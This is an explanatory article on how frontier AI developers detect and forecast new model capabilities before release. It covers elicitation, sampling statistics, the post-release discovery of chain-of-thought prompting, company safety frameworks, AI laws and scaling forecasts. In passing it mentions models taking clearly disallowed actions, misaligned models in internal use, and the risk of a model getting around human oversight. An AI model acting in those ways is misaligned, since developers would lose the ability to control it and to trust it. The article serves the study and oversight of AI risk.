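# Detecting New AI Capabilities During Development, Before They Reach Products

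## How a model can have an ability that nobody has noticed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the training method, but they don't write the model's abilities into it. An automatic process adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. People find out afterwards what the model can do, which may include translating, writing software, or finding security holes in other people's software.

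Companies that build the most advanced models try to find out what the models can do before selling them, partly because some abilities are dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual targets: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated hacking, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. But a model can have such an ability even if every test so far has missed it. Testers use "capability" to mean something a model can do under some way of using it. A latent capability is one that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Elicitation means bringing it out through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training.

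### From raw text to a product

During pretraining, the first stage of building a model, a network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but bad at following instructions. In post-training, developers make it usable by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Product work follows, and it may not change the model's weights. Engineers add filters, reduce running costs and build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A good scaffold can improve the whole system's performance without changing the model.

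Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that can be tested, so in principle testing can begin early in pretraining. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) might not be informative before fine-tuning. A model that has not yet learned to answer questions will fail a chemistry exam even if it has learned the chemistry.

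The system card, or published test record, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, describes tests on several versions of the model. Anthropic takes "snapshots" at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Most scores in the card come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. For the most severe risks, though, Anthropic tests several snapshots, looks at the trend during training, and uses the helpful-only version in some analyses. A published score therefore applies only to the version tested, and another version of the same model may score differently.

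### Four dates

Suppose that training gives a model the ability to find a certain kind of software flaw. That happens at some point in the run, perhaps over weeks, and nobody can read the date off directly. At a later date a tester notices. Staff may start using the model in their own work before or after that. Finally the ability reaches customers, usually as an advertised feature. These four dates are formation, detection, internal use and shipping, and the warning that testing provides depends on two of them:

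$$\text{lead time} = \text{shipping date} - \text{detection date}$$

If the shipping date is fixed, each week that a new ability goes undetected shortens the lead time by a week. If developers detect the ability only after shipping, the lead time is negative.

The formula does not include internal use, which matters more than release for some risks. A novice who wants help with a weapon cannot use the model until it is released. But a model that takes unexpected actions by itself can do damage inside the company that built it, and a thief can steal the weights before launch. The Frontier Model Forum cites unexpected actions and theft as reasons to test some abilities before any outside release.

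Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to measure the lead time for an ability, in this case hacking. Anthropic saw early indications during training that the model would be very strong in general, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April, when it gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It issued the system card for the model's successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, 105 days after internal use of the preview began. The early signs concerned general strength, not hacking, and Anthropic gave no calendar date for them in its account of the release decision. The shipping date could be either April, when the partners got the preview, or June, when the successor models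 came out.

### What a model can do, tends to do, and does well enough to sell

Capability is separate from propensity, which is what a model tends to do when not pushed either way. A model that could write a working attack on a web browser but nearly always refuses has the capability and a low propensity to use it. A tester who records the refusal as a failure has measured propensity instead of capability. Testers can avoid this mistake by using a helpful-only version of the model. Propensity can surprise people too. Anthropic reports rare instances of its models taking clearly disallowed actions, which is evidence about their propensity more than their capability.

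A product feature asks for more than capability. It has to work reliably, at a cost customers will bear, and somebody has to decide to sell it. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic still chose not to put it on general sale. (The company adds that its formal safety policy did not require this choice.)

Reliability is also built into the time horizon, one of the most quoted measures of AI progress, which comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task and record which tasks the model completes. They then fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success as a function of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time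 Horizons* adds that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, with around eight runs per task for each model. A model with a four-hour 50% horizon therefore fails about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, which is an impressive capability but would make a poor service. METR also computes an 80% horizon, which is nearer to what a customer would want. One of the main authors, writing for METR (2026), says people often misread the figure as how long an AI can work unattended, or wrongly treat it as precise.

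### Why a hundred failures prove so little

If a model writes a program that runs, or a proof that a computer can check, that one success shows it has the ability, as long as the success is genuine. A model can guess a four-option question correctly a quarter of the time, and it may have seen the answer in its training data. Passing a test also doesn't necessarily show that a model is dangerous. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy asked for tests hard enough to "rule in" a risk, so that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It judged existing tests inadequate for that.

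Failure is much weaker evidence, and part of the reason is arithmetic. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Let $p$ be the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that 100 in a row all fail is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that 100 straight failures leave open at the usual 95% level of confidence:

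$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

Zero successes in 100 tries is compatible with a success rate of about 3%. If an ability works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, so more than a third of teams running this test would see none. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 tries.

A 1% success rate would be far too low for a product, but someone who can check each result automatically and retry easily will almost certainly succeed eventually. Hacking often works this way because an attack either gains access or fails.

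All of this assumes that a test can miss an ability only by chance. The 3% bound holds for one prompt, one scaffold and one checkpoint, and more repetitions would not show what the model can do with a prompt that nobody tried. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about tools: a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same one with tools that come out later. It also advises caution with negative results from its most realistic exercises, which simulate a whole attack, because a flaw in the experiment may have caused the failure, rather than a limit of the model.

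Long tasks make the problem worse. The online essay *NN Inner Monologue* explains that if a task has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $P$, and any error ruins the answer, then the model answers correctly with probability $P^n$. For five steps, 90% reliability per step gives about 59% overall, and 99% gives 95%. For twenty steps, the figures are 12% and 82%. A modest improvement in reliability at each step can therefore look, from outside, like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

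### An ability that customers found first

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, is the standard example of an ability that came to light after release. OpenAI (2020) opened access to its GPT-3 models on 11 June 2020, in a private trial for approved users, and admitted in the announcement that it could not anticipate all the consequences. The next month, users discovered an ability that nobody had predicted. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of that service and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game running on GPT-3, found that the model failed at most simple multiplication when they asked for the answer outright. It could succeed if they staged a conversation in which a fictional character worked through the problem one step at a time.

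The discovery took patience. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one such user describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers after almost quitting several times. Another reader asked the game a similar question, and it unhelpfully suggested calling a function named "recursive_sum()". A commenter fairly objected that the human may be doing much of the work in demonstrations like this. Here the human did a good deal of it by splitting the task in two and running a separate copy of the model for each part.

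The objection has much less force against the later experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) put eight solved problems before each new question, with only the answers shown in the ordinary version and the working shown in the other. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, May 2022) dropped the examples and added the phrase "Let's think step by step", with a second prompt to extract the final answer. That phrase contains no information about any problem, so whatever it brought out must have come from the model. The tests were MultiArith and GSM8K, two collections of arithmetic word problems.

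| Model | Test | How the steps were prompted | Score without steps | Score with steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | MultiArith | Phrase only | 3.3% | 19.0% | Kojima and colleagues |
| Original GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | MultiArith | Eight worked examples | 8.1% | 44.3% | Kojima and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 (later GPT-3) | MultiArith | Phrase only | 17.7% | 78.7% | Kojima and colleagues |
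| text-davinci-002 (later GPT-3) | GSM8K | Eight worked examples | 15.6% | 46.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM (Google, 540 billion weights) | GSM8K | Eight worked examples | 17.9% | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |

The two rows for the original GPT-3 matter most here. That model's score on MultiArith rose more than fivefold when only the prompt changed. If the version on offer in 2022 had the same weights as the one at launch, customers already had access to this ability in 2020. Text-davinci-002 had the largest gain in percentage points, on MultiArith with the phrase alone, but OpenAI had trained it on additional data running to June 2021, so its scores cannot show what customers had in 2020.

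Kojima and colleagues also set the model to always output its most probable next word. With that setting, the plain prompt gives the same wrong answer every time, so repeating it would never have revealed the ability.

Testing a smaller model would not have revealed the ability either. Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps lowered the GSM8K score of a GPT model with 6.7 billion weights from 4.0% to 2.4%, and they estimated that the method starts to help at around 100 billion. The boundary is not sharp, since the method raised the score of the 62-billion version of PaLM from 9.6% to 29.9%. The gain came from writing the steps before answering, not from the extra length alone. Having the model print a row of dots before answering did about as well as the ordinary prompt, and so did asking for the reasoning after the answer. *NN Inner Monologue* speculates that the ability stayed hidden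 because a model like GPT-3 has no working memory except the text it has already produced, and people seldom show their working in the kind of writing it learned to imitate.

Success could depend heavily on who wrote the prompt. In their appendix, Wei and colleagues describe trying to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried their best but could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that led the model to do the task perfectly.

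The ability had formed before 11 June 2020 and shipped that day without being announced. Users detected it a few weeks later, in July, so the lead time was negative. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), and Wei and colleagues published their scores two months later.

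## When developers test, and what a result triggers

When GPT-3's users came across step-by-step reasoning in July 2020, no AI company had a public policy on when to test a model for dangerous abilities or what to do if the model had them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies, including Anthropic, that have published one. Three policies matter most here because the companies that wrote them build the strongest models: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

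Developers all follow much the same procedure. A company names a threat and decides how capable a model would have to be to make that threat serious. It picks a test that takes few resources and should give early warning, sets a warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous level, and runs the test from time to time. If a model reaches the threshold, the company runs slower tests that take more resources, decides what to do, and later tests again.

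### Naming a threat and drawing a line

Someone has to identify a threat before anyone can test for it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers and outside specialists writing threat scenarios together, based on historical cases and on what they expect future models to do. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each. That minimum is the capability threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level.

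The companies' lists of threats differ. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Google adds radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None of the four covers hacking, although Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability. This may be why the company could say that its policy had not required the decision.

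A company that relies on such a list can miss anything not on it. GPT-3's hidden ability to do arithmetic was a harmless example. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve company policies and gave most of them close to zero for ways of finding previously unknown risks.

Some thresholds are much easier to test against than others. A model reaches Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It is at least possible to imagine the experiment. The threshold for automated research is harder. One way to cross it is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers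 at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. A year at double the pace packs in two such years:

$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, so the threshold could in principle trigger a response in time. But the company admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its July 2026 revision also says that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. A company could therefore hand much of its research to models and remain below the threshold.

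### Cheap tests before expensive ones

To assess biological weapons risk, developers might first run a new model through standard biology benchmarks and check whether it scores below an older model they already consider safe. If it doesn't, they look for bottlenecks, the missing skills that stop most would-be attackers. Laboratory technique is one candidate, so testers check whether the model can help novices complete a laboratory protocol. If they find no remaining bottleneck, they simulate the core steps of an attack, with some novices using the model and others not, and compare how often each group succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum describes this order as a conceptual guide and says companies often run the tests in parallel.

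The initial comparison of broad scores works only if those scores rise with the dangerous ability. The Forum acknowledges that two models can have similar general scores but differ in a narrow skill that matters for a weapon. A new model that was stronger in that skill would pass the first stage, and developers would not run the more resource-intensive tests.

When a post-training run ends, Google staff do a quick check. They compare features such as the size, origin and general benchmark scores of checkpoints with those of the last version they assessed in full. If a model has improved enough, they may run light versions of the "early warning evaluations" that form the core of a full assessment. OpenAI also pairs automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

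### How large the safety buffer has to be

Google sets its alarms, or "alert thresholds", to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The safety buffer therefore has to cover all the growth that could happen between two tests, and it should also cover the time a company needs to respond. Let $T$ be the capability threshold, $I$ the number of months between tests, $R$ the number of months needed to put safeguards in place, and $D$ the time in which the ability doubles. The alarm should then go off at

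$$A = \frac{T}{2^{(I+R)/D}}$$

METR's time horizon gives a way to put numbers in, since METR estimated in November 2026 that it doubles about every 3.6 months. A test every three months lets the horizon grow by a factor of $2^{3/3.6}$, about 1.8, before anyone looks again. A test every six months lets it grow about 3.2 times. Suppose a company decides that a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous:

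| Months between tests | Months needed to respond | Growth to allow for | Alarm should go off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
| 6 | 0 | 3.2 times | 13 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 times | 15 hours |
| 6 | 2 | 4.7 times | 9 hours |

A company can test less often if it sets a lower alarm threshold, but it must then treat a model with a nine-hour time horizon as a warning of one with a 40-hour horizon, and accept more false alarms. The threshold should be lower still if elicitation is poor. If a better scaffold would double the measured horizon, the nine-hour threshold should drop to a little over four hours.

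The pace of progress matters as much as the interval between tests. In March 2025 METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months, which meant 1.8-fold growth in six months. The same growth now takes three months, so a company that has kept to a six-month schedule since then is in effect testing half as often relative to the pace of progress.

The formula optimistically assumes smooth growth. METR fits its trend to models from several companies, and any one company's next model can be well above that trend. Software tasks may also be a poor guide to how fast knowledge about weapons improves. None of the three companies states its thresholds in hours, so the table illustrates the problem and does not describe any company's actual triggers.

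### From fixed intervals to judgement

The first frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set numerical triggers for testing. OpenAI's, a draft from December 2023, called for new tests whenever "effective compute" (the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) more than doubled. Anthropic's called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, with a sixfold buffer. A model that had just passed could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of $6/4 = 1.5$. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

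Anthropic did not fully meet these numbers in the first year. In an October 2024 review, available on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that the latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline because staff were improving their elicitation. More worryingly, some tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, more than two and a half years after Wei and colleagues published their results on it. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and used rough estimates, because it did not know how to predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models appreciably less safe.

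It responded by loosening the rules in version 2.0, published the same month. The new version kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It dropped the sixfold buffer and the rule that testers should spend 1% of compute on elicitation. Testers should instead match the effort they would expect from an adversary and informally estimate how much further research might improve the results.

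Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 was current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. The new policy replaces the old deadlines for tests with deadlines for reports. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days earlier. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Staff could have been using the model for some time before Anthropic makes that determination.

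Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has since decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. That is 10 business days, half the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as enough for most evaluations.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
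|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trigger in the first version | 4× effective compute, or three months | 2× effective compute | 6× effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
| What starts an assessment now | Release of a significantly more capable model; a riskier model in internal use; a Risk Report every three to six months | Planned release of a frontier model; an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier | First outside release of a frontier model; a later version with materially greater ability |
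| Elicitation | "Significant effort", with no set method | Best available scaffold, on a version that rarely refuses | Suitable scaffolds and extra computation |
| After a positive result | Report on the risk and safeguards; delay in some competitive situations | Safeguards before release, and at the highest level during development | Response plan; safeguards before release and some internal use |

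As an exception to its trigger, Google may skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers and its own governance staff accept the risk.

Google wants conservative tests because outsiders may work harder than its testers to draw out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google does. There, it can check whether its own research is speeding up, which takes little effort and needs no artificial test. But a company can see a speed-up only after it has started using the model.

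### What a positive result obliges a company to do

Until 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its filters, access controls and security measures for the lower weapons threshold at least as strong as they are now. It says of the more demanding recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

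Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained this risk, and Anthropic has yet to match their safeguards. If the race is close and some competitors cannot make that argument, the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to pause. Anthropic has used that discretion, as Lotz reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no security incident had prompted the delay.

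The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve.

At Google, a model that sets off an alarm gets a closer assessment and then a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. But if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may set the alarm at a higher level instead. This is reasonable if the original level was too low, but a company in a hurry could also do it to avoid adding safeguards. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google requires safeguards on its use before outside release, but not before internal use or further training. For a critical level in AI research, it also requires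 them before "high-risk" internal use, but not before further training. Separate protections for the model's weights apply during development too, at a recommended level or another that Google considers adequate.

At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as this doesn't raise overall risk. Google also considers what other public models can already do. All three companies therefore let their rivals' conduct influence what a positive test requires, and Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry.

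### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a company can show that it meets them by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. They also run lighter tests along the way, at trigger points set in advance, based on time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. They may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they wrote themselves.

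California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law lets each company choose its own tests, thresholds and elicitation methods.

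New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to the Californian law. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An earlier text would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

These laws mostly hold companies to their own documents. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to test every three months would clearly violate its framework if it missed a test, but a violation would be very hard to prove if it had promised only to test "as appropriate". SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording, even though the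 law is meant to make their commitments binding. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document relating its practices to the Californian and European rules, and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both its legal compliance and its wider safety work.

### The grades, and the argument over fixed rules

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still score only 54%. Its lowest score in the four areas would be 39%, for risk analysis, which includes thresholds and safety margins. The assessors acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also graded what companies had written, so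 a careful company could score low because its policy is vague. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's version 3.1, so they are a poor guide to how the current policies rank.

Reviews of individual policies make similar complaints. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that policy, considers the new version better than the last but finds its section on governance thin and its reliance on Google's internal judgement too great.

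Developers argue for flexibility largely from experience. Anthropic found that a three-month deadline led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. A late test with good elicitation can be more useful than a punctual one without it, as the earlier evidence on chain-of-thought prompting shows. Tests also go out of date so quickly that asking a board to approve them in advance was impractical, and a list fixed in advance can miss a new risk or trigger an alarm far too early. Anthropic also argues against promising to stop, because if a careful company pauses alone, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

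Critics reply that outsiders cannot check a promise without numbers. Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each measurable warning sign with a specific safeguard, leave a margin in case abilities arrive unexpectedly, and commit to pausing if the safeguard isn't ready. Phrases such as "may consider" make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Anthropic's history supports them on this point. A deadline let outsiders know that its 2024 tests were three days late, but version 3.4 of its policy sets no deadline for testing.

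The critics have the stronger argument about automated tests. Anthropic's complaint about rushed work applies to thorough assessments, which need experts and weeks of effort, but it has little force against an automated test that runs on every new checkpoint or after every month of training. Developers can still use their judgement about the slower work. The EU's Code already moves in this direction by asking for lighter tests at trigger points set beforehand, though each company still chooses its own trigger points.

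Fixed rules provide a weaker basis for choosing the size of the buffer. A sixfold margin is reassuring only if someone can show that a model that passes today's test would need at least six times the compute to become dangerous. Anthropic could not show this in 2024. It considered this lack of evidence tolerable because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

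## Forecasting abilities from training loss, benchmark trends and smaller models

To justify the size of a safety buffer, a developer has to predict what a model trained with more computation will be able to do. Researchers can predict such a model's pretraining loss well. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They train a series of small models, plot each one's loss against the computation used to train it, and extend the curve to a larger model. Companies use these curves, called scaling laws, to plan very large training runs. But a low loss isn't dangerous in itself, so developers need to forecast abilities. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how to predict abilities from loss.

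### Sudden jumps, and how testers score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending a curve from the smaller models. Scores stay near chance as models grow, then rise well above it past some critical size. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), reports that Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, tests on small models would give no warning of them.

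A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the researchers' choice of score. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

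Long tasks produce this effect because the chances of success multiply from step to step. For an answer that needs ten correct steps, per-step accuracy of 60%, 80% and 95% gives:

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%, \qquad 0.8^{10} \approx 11\%, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

Accuracy per step rises by 20 points and then by 15, while the share of correct final answers rises by 10 points and then by 49. An evaluator who grades only final answers will see little of the first, larger improvement in per-step accuracy, but one who grades each step will see steady progress throughout.

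Forecasting accuracy per step is of limited help, because small errors compound over a whole answer. If someone predicts 90% accuracy per step and the model reaches 95%, the predicted accuracy on ten-step answers is about 35%, while the actual accuracy is about 60%. Many tasks also don't divide into steps that can be scored. The jump in whole-answer accuracy still matters in practice, because an attack that needs ten steps to work is not much use if one of them usually fails.

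Berti and colleagues conclude that smoother scores remove some but not all of the jumps. In some experiments, researchers trained the same model several times from different random starting points, and the results fell into two groups instead of clustering around an average. A company that trains its largest model only once can't tell beforehand which group the model will fall into, even with a perfect forecast of the average.

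### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. They also tested checkpoints of three models about every 43 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of a word). A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly got about the same scores if they had the same loss.

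On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the four harder tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of exam questions in English and Chinese, and the GSM8K word problems in both languages. Du and colleagues rescored the two exam tests using the probability that the model gave to the right option, and again using the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The flat stretch remained both times. This is good evidence that the choice of score doesn't explain every jump. However, during the flat stretch the models could have been improving at several skills that an exam question combines, and no score based on the final answer would show that.

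Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on the four hard tests. A developer with only those models could have predicted when a larger one would reach a loss of 2.2, but would have had no reason to expect its scores on those tests to improve at that point.

The figure of 2.2 also applies only to one collection of text, one architecture and one way of splitting text into tokens. Du and colleagues checked published results for Meta's LLaMA models and found that models of different sizes mostly followed a shared curve there too. But none of the six tests in that check was among the four with a threshold, so it supports the shared curve more than the threshold. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability can break down completely when the test material differs from the training data.

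### Fine-tuning a small model to predict a larger one

If small models show no sign of an ability, a forecaster can try to make it appear by fine-tuning them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine took models that scored no better than guessing on a task and fine-tuned them on varying numbers of examples. The more examples they used, the less capable a model had to be before it started to succeed. They fitted a curve to how this threshold moved and used it to estimate where the threshold would be without fine-tuning.

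They tested this on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger public models had already shown the jump in performance, so they could check their predictions. In some cases they correctly predicted whether a model with up to four times the training compute would have the ability. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months. That would be useful warning, and it is close to the interval several companies once set between tests.

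The method needs many worked examples, though. These are plentiful for arithmetic, but almost nobody has thousands of good examples of planning a biological attack, and collecting them would itself be hazardous. A successful result can also be hard to interpret, because fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as bring out one it already has.

PassUntil, another method in Berti and colleagues' survey, needs no extra training. The tester has a model attempt each task until it succeeds, which lets them measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. A model that improved from one success in 10,000 tries to one in 1,000 would score zero both times on most benchmarks, but a forecaster can fit a curve to the rates PassUntil measures. The method works only for tasks where a computer can check the answers quickly.

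### Putting many tests on one scale

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models, rather than training their own, for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. The first combination explains around 80% of the variation, according to Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). This means that a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, and a few numbers can summarize its general ability.

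Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves that relate these few numbers to the score on a harder task. Several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth curves that could have been found using smaller models. The team could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, working through a task with tools, from its scores on simpler tests. But forecasts from general strength are weakest for the models that matter most here, those trained heavily on one skill, such as hacking. Such a model can be far better at that skill than one would predict from the general factor.

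The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, also reduces many benchmarks to one number. It deals with the problem that no benchmark stays useful for long, since early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. ECI uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. In a standard version of the theory, the expected score is

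$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a model ten points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and one 40 points above it should score 98%. At that point the benchmark can no longer separate good models from better ones. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because overlapping results link the benchmarks.

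Anthropic's version, AECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without this training, the best score has risen by only 6 points a year.

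Extending this trend in a straight line could give a wrong forecast, because its slope has changed before. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Extending the earlier trend for two years from that date would have given a forecast about 14 points too low, which is nearly a year of progress at the new rate. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning works best where a grader can tell right from wrong.

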